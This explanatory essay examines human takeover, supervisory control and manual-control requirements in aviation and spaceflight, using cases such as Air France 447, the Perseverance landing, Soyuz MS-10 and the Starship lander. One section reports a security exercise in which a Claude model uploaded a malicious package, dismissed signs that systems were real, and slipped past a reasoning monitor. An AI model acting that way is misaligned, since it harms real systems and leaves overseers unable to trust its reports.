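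The pilot above the boulders can gain time by slowing the descent, if there is fuel to spare, but an engine failure leaves no time to gain. Bainbridge concluded that only a reliable automatic response is adequate for failures that develop within a few seconds. She wrote that if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant.

At higher altitudes, a crew has time to help. In *A Preliminary Analysis of Failure Detection and Guidance System Monitoring*, Hackler (1966) worked out which failures Apollo crews could detect during the long braking burn towards the Moon. The lander carried a main guidance system and a second one for aborts. If the two disagreed, the crew would know that one was wrong but not which, so they needed a third measurement, such as the landing radar or tracking from Earth. The radar was an independent check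 only until the main system began using radar data to correct its own figures.

The worrying failures were slow ones, such as a drifting accelerometer. For one of the most sensitive instruments, the error had to reach about nine times its normal size and last seven minutes before the lander could no longer abort safely. The crew would almost certainly notice an error of about five times the normal size. They would have time to compare three sets of figures in seven minutes, but at 100 metres up they would have to rely on what they already knew.

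### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The computers detected that the speed readings disagreed, and the autopilot disconnected. The captain was on a rest break, and two co-pilots were at the controls.

The pilots noticed at once, because an alarm sounds when the autopilot disconnects. One took the controls within about a second, and roughly ten seconds later the other correctly said that they had lost the airspeed readings. The fault was also fairly harmless. The readings came back within about a minute, and until then the crew could have kept flying safely by holding the nose angle and engine power roughly steady.

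Instead, the co-pilot who was flying pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet and lost speed, and about 45 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, a continuous stall warning began. A stalled wing has lost much of its lift, and the pilot has to push the nose down to recover, but he mostly kept pulling it up. The aircraft hit the water about four minutes and twenty seconds after the disconnection, and nothing in the recordings indicates that the crew ever identified the stall.

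The automation made the diagnosis harder. In normal operation, the A330's flight computers stop the pilot from stalling the aircraft. Without reliable airspeed readings, they switched to a mode that lacked this protection. Later the measured speed fell so low that the computers treated the data as invalid and silenced the stall warning, although the aircraft was still stalled. When the pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again, so the right action seemed to make things worse. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and had to work out what was happening without having seen how it began.

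The French investigators found that the co-pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. They had never practised the skill they needed, so this was not quite skill fade and was much closer to Bainbridge's main point. The autopilot had flown nearly all of the cruise on their earlier flights too, then left them with a situation that its designers had not automated. The designers could have automated it, since software can hold the nose and power steady for a minute.

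The crew had about 45 seconds before the stall and could still have recovered for a while after it began, so they did not simply run out of time. Adding up the time needed for each stage of a takeover can show that a rescue is impossible, but even when there is enough time, the pilot may misdiagnose the problem.

### One pilot at the controls

Aircraft makers have proposed leaving one pilot at the controls of an airliner during the cruise while the other sleeps. In 2025 EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, concluded that research could not sufficiently show that, in today's cockpits, this would be as safe as flying with two pilots. Its main concerns were that the lone pilot might fall ill, get drowsy or need the toilet, that no colleague would be there to cross-check their actions, and that the other pilot might be groggy after waking.

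Letting one pilot rest while the other flies alone adds a second takeover when a serious fault occurs. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) describes how the pilot flying has to wake the other and explain the situation while dealing with it. Manufacturers expect rests of two hours or more. European guidance now limits a pilot's nap in the cockpit to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up properly, and earlier studies suggest that grogginess can last up to 35 minutes.

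In small simulator trials, grogginess did not measurably affect how crews handled an interrupted rest. But the crews said they found it hard to work as a team again, partly because one of them had been out of touch for so long. Most participants in related trials also had trouble following the rule that a newly woken pilot should wait before joining in, particularly when that pilot was the captain.

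EASA had already postponed its decision on new rules from 2027 to 2030, according to Aviacionline's *EASA Delays Decision on Reduced-Crew Operations to 2030*. The agency next plans to develop a "smart cockpit" that reduces pilots' workload and monitors their alertness, and to test it with two pilots first. It will reconsider smaller crews only if the technology proves useful in normal service.

A spacecraft's whole crew may be asleep when an alarm sounds. Mission control can watch the craft near Earth, and an orbiting capsule can often wait half an hour while its crew wake up, but a lander cannot wait that long.

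### Practice and displays

Bainbridge's simplest remedy is to let operators run the plant by hand for a short time in every shift. Where that isn't possible, they need a simulator, which must be very realistic if they have to learn fast reactions. Nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault, so she recommends training people in general problem-solving strategies rather than specific responses.

On longer Space Shuttle missions, commanders practised landing with an onboard trainer. According to Wood (2024), in *Overview of Human Research Program (HRP) Sponsored Sensorimotor Research*, one commander said the trainer had helped him fly through an attack of vertigo, and another said it had shown him he was lagging behind the guidance. These accounts are anecdotal, and both commanders might have landed well without the trainer.

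Marquez and Ramirez suggest giving pilots frequent faults while they learn, but also testing them when faults are rare. They also cite research suggesting that occasional fake failures during quiet periods might keep people alert. Bainbridge warns that operators will stop trusting a computer that seems to fail often. Using a separate training simulator avoids this problem, since its faults are not evidence of how reliable the real autopilot is.

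Displays can help crews notice and diagnose a failure faster. In the icing test, the control column moved with the autopilot, and pilots with their hands on the column noticed the ice 23 seconds earlier on average than the others. In many newer aircraft, the controls stay still on autopilot. A spacecraft could show which way its autopilot keeps pushing, so that the crew would see a steady correction building up before it reached its limit.

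Showing pilots what the automation will do next is harder. Bainbridge argued that if people have to check a computer's decisions, the computer must make them using methods and at a speed that people can follow, even if this is less efficient. A conventional optimiser produces a whole planned path that a screen can draw, but a learned controller may output only the next command. Software could run the controller forward in a simulation to predict its path, but if the navigation is wrong, the predicted path will also be wrong and will look as convincing as a correct one.

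### Handing over part of the job

A pilot can also take over choosing the landing point and leave the flying to the autopilot. *Human-Automation Task Allocation in Lunar Landing* (Wen, 2011) compared ways of dividing the work in 160 simulated landings, using mathematical models in place of a real pilot. The lander used the least fuel and came closest to its target when the human made the decisions and the automation flew. Most of the variation in fuel use came from the runs where the human flew.

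Results based on real pilots are less favourable to them. *Examination of Human Performance during Lunar Landing* (Chua, Feigh and Braun, 2010) used experimental data to compare the landing sites chosen by pilots with those chosen by an automatic system. The pilots did as well or better in only 18 per cent of the relevant cases, and they needed more fuel. Letting the pilot choose therefore makes most sense when the pilot has information that the software lacks, for example that the lander's hazard map looks wrong.

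Changing the landing point works better if the pilot does not start flying by hand at the same time. In Hainley's experiment, subjects who changed the landing point during an approach followed the guidance less accurately after the switch to manual control. A new landing point does not help with a failed engine or a bad altitude reading, because the autopilot still needs a working engine and an accurate altitude reading to get there.

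Automation can also hand over control in stages. Hainley's experiment had three manual modes, in which the pilot controlled only pitch, all three rotations, or all three rotations and the rate of descent. Designers hope for a "graceful" change, which *Pilot Performance, Workload, and Situation Awareness During Lunar Landing Mode Transitions* (2013), the journal version of the experiment, defines as one without an unsafe drop in flying performance or an unacceptable change in workload or awareness. In approaches without a new landing point, errors grew with each more difficult mode. In Kaderka's experiments, too, pilots' workload rose and their awareness fell steadily with each extra axis they controlled.

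Bainbridge thought that automatic systems should instead "fail obviously". A controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until it is beyond control, as the autopilot hid the ice. The two ideas are compatible if every step down to a simpler mode is unmistakable and leaves the pilot with something simple to do. Air France 447 shows how hard that is. Its computers switched to a simpler mode, the cockpit displayed the change and one of the co-pilots read it out, but the crew then stalled the aircraft, which no longer had stall protection.

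### After months of coasting to Mars

A crew on the way to Mars would have months to practise, so skill fade should be the easiest of these problems to fix. Preparing for the return of gravity is harder. Moore and colleagues tested astronauts after long missions and found that they had trouble mainly when they had to do two things at once, and that they recovered within about four days. Taking over a lander means doing several things at once, within minutes of feeling gravity again. Wood adds that these tests began more than 24 hours after the astronauts landed, so they probably missed the worst impairment.

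Long missions also affect balance more than short ones. *Effects of short-duration spaceflight on the execution of critical mission tasks* reports that the time astronauts took to stand up from a chair and steady themselves rose from 1.9 to 4.2 seconds after long missions, but did not change significantly after short ones. The test did not measure piloting, but balance may matter when landing a spacecraft, since Apollo's commanders flew their landers standing.

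NASA is studying the problem by having International Space Station astronauts land a virtual spacecraft on a laptop before, during and right after their missions. Wood's outline of the study includes a task in which they supervise an automatic landing and decide whether to divert. It also compares their practice late in the mission with their performance after landing, which should show whether skill in weightlessness carries over. Researchers can also disturb the sense of balance with a device that passes a weak current behind the ears. Astronauts who tried it said it reproduced at least half of what they had felt after a flight, and it made pilots crash more often in simulated Shuttle landings. Crews could perhaps use a similar device to train for disorientation.

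Choosing a new landing point is the remedy that best suits such a crew, because it takes a decision and a button press rather than a steady hand or a reliable sense of tilt. A staged handover suits them worst, since each stage gives more of the flying to pilots who are at their least capable. If a Mars lander's main autopilot fails, a simpler autopilot should probably take over. Some steps happen too fast for a person to take over at all. In Malyuta and colleagues' Mars landing, lighting the engine one second late meant a crash, and a pilot would need most of that second just to notice that the engine had not lit.

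## Human oversight without hand-flying

When a failure leaves no time for a takeover, people can still control the flight through decisions they made earlier. They choose the destination, write the rules for stopping, approve each new phase and change the software. Engineers call it supervisory control when a person sets goals and limits and a computer steers within them. The person is "in the loop" if the computer has to wait for their answer, and "on the loop" if it doesn't.

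### Goals, rules and go/no-go decisions

Software did most of the steering on Artemis II, but people still decided where Orion went and when. The capsule spent its first day in a long loop around the Earth while the crew and controllers tested it. On 2 April 2026, the mission management team approved a burn of five minutes and 49 seconds towards the Moon (NASA, *Artemis II Flight Day 2*, 2026). They had to decide beforehand because the burn would put the crew on a path that did not return to Earth until late the following week (CBS News, *Artemis II crew cleared to depart Earth orbit, head for moon*, 2026). The next day, controllers cancelled the first planned course correction because Orion was already on a precise path (NASA, *Artemis II Flight Day 3*, 2026).

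Flight rules let people make such decisions months in advance. Managers, astronauts, controllers and contractors agreed on them before each Apollo mission (Keyser, 1974, *Apollo Experience Report*). The rules covered how well each system had to work and when to abort. They also set go/no-go points, where the team checked the ship and crew before committing them to the next phase. About 80 per cent of the problems that came up in flight, large and small, already had a written response. Controllers solved the rest with the same reasoning, but had little or no time to test their answers in a simulator.

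Under one Apollo 11 rule, the crew had to abort the powered descent if all telemetry (the engineering data the lunar lander sent by radio) stopped before they reached low gate, a point about 500 feet up. Below low gate, they were to carry on and land. Nobody would have had time to debate this in the last minute before touchdown.

The teams had argued about telemetry before the flight. Planners found that at some landing sites the lander would lose its data link between 50,000 and 20,000 feet. Managers refused to redesign the lander because that would add weight, cost and delay. The astronauts thought voice contact was enough and did not want a rule requiring them to turn the lander to point its antenna, but the controllers wanted data throughout. After discussions and simulations, the crew agreed to turn the lander if necessary, and the controllers accepted that they needed only enough data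 for each go/no-go decision. Keyser warns that failing to act because nobody knows who has the authority can be as disastrous as acting wrongly.

People can also change what the computer will do later in the flight. Before Starliner returned without a crew in 2024, for example, controllers disabled the software that shut off suspect thrusters. They accepted a greater risk of damaging a thruster to reduce the risk of losing one when the capsule needed it. A software change can affect every later manoeuvre, so a faulty change may do more harm than a single bad command.

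### How delay moves decisions to the crew

Radio signals travel at about 300,000 kilometres a second. The Moon is about 384,000 kilometres away, so a signal takes 1.3 seconds to get there. The distance to Mars varies between roughly 55 million and 400 million kilometres, which gives a one-way delay of 3 to 22 minutes. If d is the one-way delay, controllers on Earth can respond to a fault only if

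2d + t_decide ≤ t_left

where t_decide is the time they need to decide what to do and t_left is the time before the fault does its damage. The delay counts twice because the news has to reach Earth and the command has to travel back.

*Effects of Communication Delay on Human Spaceflight Missions* (Parisi, Panontin and colleagues, 2023) examines incidents from Apollo and the International Space Station to estimate which jobs would move from the ground to the crew as the delay grew.

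| Round-trip delay | What the crew would have to take on |
|---|---|
| Almost none, as in Earth orbit | Little, since controllers can command nearly everything |
| About 3 seconds, as on Apollo | Piloting |
| 5 to 10 seconds | Complex work without live supervision |
| 1 to 5 minutes | Some urgent decisions |
| About 10 minutes | Running the ship from moment to moment |

The figures above three seconds are rough guesses, because no crew has flown with longer delays. Future lunar crews may be the first to do so. Parisi and colleagues expect them to face round trips of 5 to 14 seconds because NASA's deep-space radio network adds its own delays. With a longer delay, some warnings from Earth might come too late. During Apollo 16, for example, controllers watching a moonwalk on video noticed loose straps on one astronaut's tool harness and told his crewmate to secure them before they snagged.

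A 2013 failure on the space station gives an idea of how much work would move to a Mars crew. The pump in one of the station's two cooling loops shut down, and the other loop could not cool everything. Controllers restarted the pump and worked out which equipment to switch off, while engineers searched records kept only on the ground. A faulty valve kept the restarted loop too cold. Teams worked around the clock for 12 days, and astronauts eventually replaced the pump module on a spacewalk.

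On the way to Mars, four astronauts would have to sort through about 30 alarms, restart the pump and choose what to switch off, all before Earth could reply. Controllers would not send commands blindly to a ship whose condition might have changed since its last message, but they could still help with analysis and longer-term planning. In *The Impact of Delayed Communication on NASA's Human-Systems Operations*, Parisi, McTigue and colleagues (2024) count 33 urgent, unexpected station failures of unknown origin between 2001 and 2019, or about 1.7 a year. At that rate, a crew on a three-year trip would face about five. The researchers' review found no experiment that tested people on such failures with the longest Mars communication delay.

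McBrayer, Chai and Judd calculate in *Communication Delays, Disruptions, and Blackouts for Crewed Mars Missions* that the Sun would interrupt contact with Earth for two to three weeks on each mission they examined. A relay satellite could send signals around the Sun, but would add about five minutes to the delay each way. Someone aboard therefore needs the authority to run the ship without Earth's help, although very little of that work involves flying it by hand.

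### Approving a Mars landing from Earth

NASA's Perseverance rover landed on Mars on 18 February 2021, when a signal took 11 minutes and 22 seconds to reach Earth. The descent took about seven minutes, according to the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs the mission. Counting from the moment the craft met the atmosphere:

- At about 7 minutes, the rover was on the ground.
- At 11 minutes 22 seconds, Earth received the news that the craft had entered the atmosphere.
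- At 22 minutes 44 seconds, the earliest possible reply would have reached Mars, nearly 16 minutes after the landing.

Landing when Mars is closest to Earth would hardly help. Signals would still take three minutes each way, so a reply to the first one would arrive six minutes into the descent, and controllers could do nothing about any fault that began after the first minute. That includes faults during the parachute's opening, which happened about four minutes after entry on Perseverance, and during the engine burn.

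Before entry, controllers had much more influence. SpaceNews reported that on 12 February they sent the "DO EDL" (entry, descent and landing) command, which started the craft's preparations. Keith Comeaux, the mission's deputy chief engineer, told Tech Briefs that navigators tracked the craft closely for the last five days. They could order a small course correction in the final day or two, or send the guidance software a better estimate of the craft's position.

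The computer then made the decisions that depended on the descent. It chose when to open the parachute, worked out its position from camera images and selected the safest spot it could reach, with the ability to move the touchdown point by up to 600 metres. People had already picked the crater, mapped its hazards and approved the method for choosing a landing spot, but they didn't know which spot the computer would choose.

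### A launch abort in under four seconds

People can also be too slow to control a rocket when they are aboard it. On 11 October 2018, Alexey Ovchinin and Nick Hague launched towards the space station in Soyuz MS-10. A sensor on one of the rocket's four side boosters had been bent during assembly, and it failed to open a valve that should have vented oxygen to push the spent booster clear. The booster struck the rocket's core.

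*Soyuz MS-10 abort caused by sensor failure at booster separation* (Bergin, 2018) reports that the boosters began to separate 117.80 seconds after launch and that the capsule's computer commanded an abort at about 121.6 seconds, after the collision had pushed the rocket several degrees off course. Small rockets pulled the capsule away, and the crew landed safely after enduring about seven times normal gravity, according to CBS News' *Russians blame Soyuz launch abort on "deformed" sensor*.

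The whole sequence took less than four seconds. The two men felt a violent jolt, but crews often feel one when the boosters separate, so they could not have known from the jolt alone that they needed to abort. The computer could compare the rocket's measured angle with a set limit.

Engineers had chosen the conditions for an abort long before the flight. SAE International's *Soyuz MS-10 launch abort prompts investigation into booster anomaly* (2018) lists early separation of a booster, low thrust, loss of pressure in an engine and loss of guidance. Choosing such limits is a form of control, and it is difficult because limits that are too tight will make the computer abandon a working rocket and put the crew through a needless rough landing, while limits that are too loose may let the capsule leave too late.

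In September 1983, a fire on the launch pad burned through the wiring of a Soyuz abort system, and controllers had to trigger the escape by radio. The capsule got away seconds before the rocket exploded. Human backup worked because the controllers had a few seconds to act, which they would not have had if the rocket had been breaking up in flight.

### Rockets that end their own flights

A rocket that strays towards a town can kill people, so launch sites need a way to destroy it or cut its engines. For decades, a range safety officer watched radar and telemetry and sent the command by radio. The officer had three to five seconds to act, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *A Better Backup Plan for the Unthinkable*. Sending the command took part of that time, leaving about two and a half seconds to interpret the data and decide.

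In an autonomous flight termination system, a unit aboard the rocket determines whether to end the flight. NASA's *Autonomous Flight Termination System (AFTS)* describes a unit that weighs less than three pounds (1.4 kilograms) and tracks the rocket with satellite navigation and inertial sensors. Before launch, engineers load rules about where the rocket may go, and the unit ends the flight if the rocket breaks one.

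Removing the officer saves three to five seconds. A rocket moving at two kilometres a second covers six to ten kilometres in that time, so the computer can let it fly that much closer to a danger line before acting. Some rockets that an officer would have had to destroy may therefore get a chance to recover.

Cost was a reason to automate, as well as speed. A Space Force commander quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Automating Launch Safety Is Helping the Space Force Speed Up the Tempo* said a launch with a human officer used about 16 tracking and command systems on the ground, compared with about five for an automatic one. SpaceX first used the automatic system at Cape Canaveral's range in February 2017. Vandenberg Space Force Base's *Flight Termination System* gives 1 October 2025 as the deadline for rockets on both US coastal ranges to switch, and lists resilience, cost and the need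 to handle more launches as reasons.

Once such a rocket has left the ground, the range cannot destroy it by radio, so an officer who sees the box making a mistake cannot override it. Safety staff still decide whether the range is clear, the weather is acceptable and engineers have loaded the right rules, and they investigate accidents.

Human safety officers could be misled. When Rocket Lab, a launch company, first flew its Electron rocket in May 2017, safety officials ended the flight although nothing was wrong with the rocket, because a contractor had set up ground equipment incorrectly and the telemetry dropped out. An onboard unit that decides whether to end a flight does not depend on that radio link, but it can fail because of bad navigation data or a badly written rule. NASA therefore required redundant parts and a reliability of at least 99.9 per cent. Before relying on the unit,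 Rocket Lab also flew it on four Electron launches in "shadow mode", in which it made decisions but could not carry them out.

On a crewed rocket, NASA says the box could either end the flight itself or only advise the crew. With people aboard, the capsule needs time to get clear before the rocket is destroyed.

### A rover route that could wait

Engineers had far more time to check the first AI-planned drives on another planet, which Perseverance made on 8 and 10 December 2025. Human planners normally study the ground and mark waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, and the rover's navigation software steers around obstacles between them. For these drives, JPL gave the planning to Claude, a general-purpose AI model made by Anthropic.

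The model used orbital photographs and slope data to identify hazards such as boulders and sand ripples, then produced a continuous path with waypoints. JPL's engineers ran the commands through a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover. According to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), they verified more than 500,000 telemetry variables before sending anything to Mars. The rover drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 metres on the second.

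Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that the engineers reviewed the route and made minor changes. They adjusted the path at one narrow corridor, where pictures from the rover's own cameras, which the model did not have, gave a clearer view of sand ripples on either side. Sand is a serious hazard for rovers. NASA's Spirit got stuck in it in 2009 and never drove again.

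Two short drives are too few to compare the model's judgment with that of experienced planners. The engineers estimate that using it could halve planning time. The arrangement suits a rover well because a parked rover can wait while people check a route and, if necessary, draw another.

### When approval is real

Pressing "approve" does not always give a person control over what happens next. The rover engineers had control because they had time to examine the route, information that the model lacked, a safe alternative and the power to refuse. If any one of these is missing, the approval becomes weaker or purely formal.

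An agent that proposes an action every ten seconds will produce 360 in an hour. A person who needs a minute to check each one can review only 60, so the other 300 will go unchecked or hold up the work. People can avoid this by approving a plan, a speed limit or an abort rule in advance and letting the agent handle the individual steps.

Designers also have to decide what the spacecraft does if nobody answers. A capsule at a safe hold point can stay where it is, just as it would if the answer were "no". A lander 100 metres above the Moon can't wait, so it has to follow a default that somebody approved earlier.

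Independent information matters because a checker that relies on the planner's data can repeat the planner's mistakes. Suppose that one plan in a hundred contains a dangerous error. If a checker with separate data catches nine out of ten of these, one dangerous plan in a thousand gets through. If the checker sees only the data that misled the planner, the rate may stay close to one in a hundred. The digital twin could catch commands that the rover's software would mishandle, but the pictures from the ground were a better check of the sand map's accuracy. Automation bias can weaken even a good check, since people who have approved a hundred sound plans may look less carefully at the next one.

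When controllers sent the "DO EDL" command for Perseverance's landing, they had no usable alternative. The craft was heading straight for Mars and could not brake into orbit. They could adjust its aim, but refusing to land would have meant losing the rover. NASA made the important decision when it launched the craft, or even earlier, when it accepted the landing system. The Artemis II managers did have a usable alternative, because if they had voted against the burn to the Moon, Orion could have stayed in Earth orbit and then come home.

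The power to refuse depends on the organisation as well as the controls, as some of Starliner's engineers found. Schedules, contracts or colleagues can make it very difficult for a manager to say no, even with every technical means of doing so.

### Who takes the blame

When an automated craft crashes, the person nearest the controls may get the blame for a failure they could not have prevented. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". She argues that the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

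One of Elish's examples is Air France 447. Her argument does not fully clear the co-pilot, who made the fatal inputs, but gaps in his training and a misleading stall warning also contributed. After the 1997 Mir collision, Russian officials at first blamed the station's commander, Vasily Tsibliyev, although planners had switched off his radar.

Investigators don't always do this. After the SpaceShipTwo crash, they mainly blamed the builder, not the co-pilot. That seems fair, because the builder had years to add a better lock and the co-pilot had seconds to get the timing right. The conditions that make approval real can also help assign blame. A supervisor who had ten seconds, one faulty display and no way to stop the machine deserves much less blame than a manager who had months to review the design.

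*More than machines*, an essay in The Space Review about AI in space exploration, asks who should be responsible for an autonomous system's decisions and raises the concern that controllers increasingly monitor machines instead of directing them. It recommends leaving routine work such as collision avoidance to software and critical decisions to people. That is a sensible goal, but the two categories overlap, because a collision can kill a crew and there may be no time to consult them about how to avoid it.

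Flight rules can specify before launch who sets each limit, who may change it and who must act when the spacecraft reaches it. With automatic flight termination, for example, responsibility shifts from the officer at the console to the people who wrote, tested and loaded the rules. Regardless of who holds that responsibility, the 1972 Liability Convention requires the state that launches a space object to compensate for damage the object causes on the ground, even if no one was at fault.

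### Giving command to a general AI agent

A narrow flight controller has few ways to exceed its authority. The network on InnoCube might turn the satellite the wrong way, but it cannot change the mission plan. A general AI agent, usually a language model with access to software tools, chooses its own steps towards a goal. If it commanded a spacecraft, it could change plans, send commands to many systems and decide whether to report a problem.

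*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software library while repeatedly writing that its surroundings were simulated. When researchers reran parts of the exercise with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. A monitoring program that read the model's reasoning missed the incident because it accepted the model's explanation.

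This evidence applies only partly to spaceflight. The models worked on hacking exercises without their usual safeguards, and the incidents do not show how often an AI commander would misjudge an emergency. Anthropic found no concealment and no goals beyond the assigned task, so these models did not behave like HAL in *2001*. The results also do not apply to narrow controllers, which do not reason about whether their surroundings are real.

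A model explained away evidence that should have made it stop, and the same behavior would be worrying on a spacecraft. An AI commander would probably train on thousands of simulated emergencies, so it might mistake a real alarm for another exercise. It might also dismiss a bad distance reading as noise because it had orders to dock. A monitor that relied on the commander's explanation could make the same mistake. Runtime assurance with separate sensors would be a better safeguard, and so would a hold command that the commander could not block. When JPL used Claude to plan the rover's route, it kept a simpler safeguard by having engineers decide whether to send the commands Claude wrote.

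## The rules that require manual control, and the dispute over lunar landers

NASA's human-rating standard requires that a crew be able to fly their spacecraft by hand, but does not require them to do so. A capsule that docks itself on every flight complies as long as the crew could have bypassed the automation and flown the approach. NASA and SpaceX disagree about whether the company's Starship lander, one of two that could carry astronauts to the Moon's surface in 2028, gives its crew enough manual control.

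### What the crew must be able to do

NASA's requirements go beyond steering. The crew must be able to operate a system themselves wherever the mission depends on their doing so, or where doing so would prevent a catastrophe or an abort. They must also be able to override high-level automation, for example by stopping an automatic abort or a change of flight mode.

The rules do not require a manual override where switching to manual control would itself cause a catastrophe. They also do not require steering control early in a launch, or while the craft hangs under parachutes and nobody could steer it anyway. Neither steering exception covers a landing on the Moon, which has no air for parachutes, so the lander depends on its engines until touchdown.

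NASA also requires a spacecraft to survive at least one mistaken action by anyone who commands it, including controllers on the ground, even after any single system has failed. SpaceShipTwo would not have met this requirement, because releasing one lock too early destroyed it.

NASA gives reasons for requiring manual control, but no figures. It calls control of the flight path "a fundamental element of crew survival" and says that in many situations the crew improve the performance of the whole system. It also accepts that proving complex software will never behave dangerously is hard, so the spacecraft needs a way to limit the damage if it does.

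The point about software is the most convincing of these, and it applies even more to a neural network, which engineers cannot analyse as fully as a hand-written control law. But it is an argument for having a backup, which could be a second program. Whether crews improve performance depends on the fault. The Gemini 8 crew did, but the Soyuz crew could have done nothing in the four seconds before the 2018 abort.

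An Apollo-era account on the website of the NASA Office of Logic Design assigns tedious, repetitive tasks to the machine and leaves the pilot to choose between data sources, select control modes and switch to backup systems. Apollo came to rely more on automatic modes as engineers gained experience. They reworked the rendezvous programs to need far less input from the crew, but made sure the pilot could always monitor the sequence and apply a backup solution. Under this scheme, the pilot mostly diagnoses problems and chooses between options, and does little steering.

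NASA copied the wording of the requirements in the 2023 standard unchanged from an earlier directive. It put off many of its own specialists' comments until a future revision, which will take account of its plans for the Moon and Mars and its new commercial partnerships. NASA's list of human-rating documents gives the 2023 edition. Missions beyond Earth orbit also have their own requirements, and *Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards* (Bayt, 2024) is the second revision of these.

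### Backups that fail in different ways

NASA requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe. It exempts a few kinds of failure, such as the collapse of the main structure, which engineers control with safety margins instead. Carrying two of everything may not be enough to meet the requirement, because two identical parts can fail for the same reason.

Suppose a flight computer fails on one flight in a thousand. If two such computers fail independently, both will fail on the same flight about once in a million flights. But if one failure in ten has a cause that affects both computers, such as a mistake in their shared software, both will fail together about once in 10,000 flights, a hundred times as often. A third identical computer would hardly help, because it would contain the same mistake. On the lunar lander Hakuto-R 1, for example, extra computers running the same software would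 also have rejected the correct radar reading at the crater rim.

Dissimilar redundancy means having a backup that does the same job in a different way. It protects a crew only if the backup does not share the part that fails. NASA gives the example of two different systems whose power cables run through the same conduit. If something cuts the conduit, the crew lose both systems.

A dissimilar backup does not have to be a pilot. The Soyuz capsule normally steers during re-entry by rolling to point its small lift in the right direction. If the main attitude control fails, the capsule can make a ballistic entry, in which it stops steering and spins slowly so that the lift cancels out. The crew feel a much stronger deceleration and land short of their target. This happened to the crew of Expedition 6, who had to wait in a survival situation because the recovery teams did not know exactly where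 they were. Engineers then added a location system, which worked when the Expedition 15 crew came down the same way. The ballistic entry saved both crews without anyone having to fly the capsule.

A pilot can serve as a backup to the guidance computer, because someone looking out of a window doesn't rely on its software and is unlikely to make the same mistake. The amount of protection depends on what the hand controls share with the autopilot. NASA accepts hand controls that bypass only the guidance software, but prefers a separate flight control system.

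| What fails | Controls that bypass only guidance | Controls with a separate flight control system |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance chooses a bad path | Crew can correct it | Crew can correct it |
| Navigation gives a wrong position | Crew need a window or another instrument | Crew can use the separate system's own sensors, if it has any |
| The main flight computers stop | Crew cannot steer | Crew can steer |
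| Something cuts a power cable that both systems use | Crew cannot steer | Crew cannot steer |
| The main engine fails | Crew cannot restore the thrust | Crew cannot restore the thrust |

A separate system adds expense and weight, uses power and gives engineers more parts to test. NASA warns that the added complexity can make the whole ship less safe, which is a reason to ask how much risk the hand controls would remove before fitting them.

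### Testing the hand controls

Controls that respond badly can be as dangerous as none, so NASA also sets a standard for handling. Test pilots rate a craft on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (excellent) to 10 (uncontrollable). After flying a set task, the pilot answers up to three questions:

1. Could you keep the craft under control? If not, the rating is 10.
2. Could you do the task adequately with a tolerable workload? If not, it is between 7 and 9.
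3. Was the craft satisfactory without improvement? If not, it is between 4 and 6. If it was, the pilot gives it 1, 2 or 3.

NASA requires a rating of 3 or better when the flight controls are working normally, but may accept 4 to 6 if the task is inherently difficult or failures have weakened the controls. A spacecraft can therefore qualify on flights where everything worked, although the crew are most likely to need manual control when something has broken. In 2024, Starliner's commander, Butch Wilmore, found the capsule sluggish after it lost thrusters.

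The main manual test on Crew Dragon's first crewed flight, in May 2020, took place near the station on the second day. Doug Hurley briefly flew the capsule from the touchscreen, then handed control back, and the capsule docked itself.

Orion's crew did more hand-flying on Artemis II, in two sessions that tested different skills. Victor Glover rehearsed docking for 70 minutes, using a nearby object to judge his distance and drift. Christina Koch and Jeremy Hansen spent 41 minutes comparing two thruster modes in deep space, with no other object nearby. NASA dropped a third session. The two completed sessions took less than two hours of a flight of about nine days.

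Glover clearly enjoyed his turn. "I'm still blown away by that trust," he said, according to *Artemis II pilot thanks NASA for letting him fly Orion by hand*. A pilot who enjoys hand-flying may rate it generously, so it helps to collect ratings from several pilots and to set limits for adequate flying in advance.

In all these tests, the crew knew when they would take control and could hand it back to the autopilot. The tests were good evidence that people can steer these capsules, but they gave almost no evidence about how quickly a surprised crew would take over or how well they would fly with half the displays wrong.

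### Crew Dragon's waiver

NASA gave SpaceX a waiver for Crew Dragon, formally accepting the spacecraft even though it did not meet the manual-control requirement. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* (2026) reports that NASA's inspector general, the agency's internal watchdog, saw an important difference between that case and Starship, because SpaceX had flown a cargo version of Dragon for years before Dragon carried astronauts.

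This experience included little automatic docking. By May 2020, about 20 cargo Dragons had flown to the station and back with no one aboard to steer them, but the station's robotic arm had caught each one on arrival, so none had docked. Before the first crew flew, a Dragon had docked automatically only once, on a test flight in March 2019.

Automating a capsule is also less risky than automating a lander, because a capsule can usually wait near the station and returns to Earth under parachutes, while a lander has only minutes of fuel.

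SpaceX has completed 12 crewed missions in Crew Dragon since NASA certified it in 2020, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General. The capsule has worked well, but 12 missions are too few to show that NASA was right to waive the requirement, because a fault that would strand a crew without manual control might appear only once in hundreds of flights.

### The argument over Starship

The inspector general's audit of the lunar landers (IG-26-004), published on 10 March 2026, found that NASA and SpaceX disagree on whether Starship meets "the intent of the Agency's manual control requirement", as quoted by ArcaMax. NASA's list of risks for the lander programme showed a "worsening trend" for manual control.

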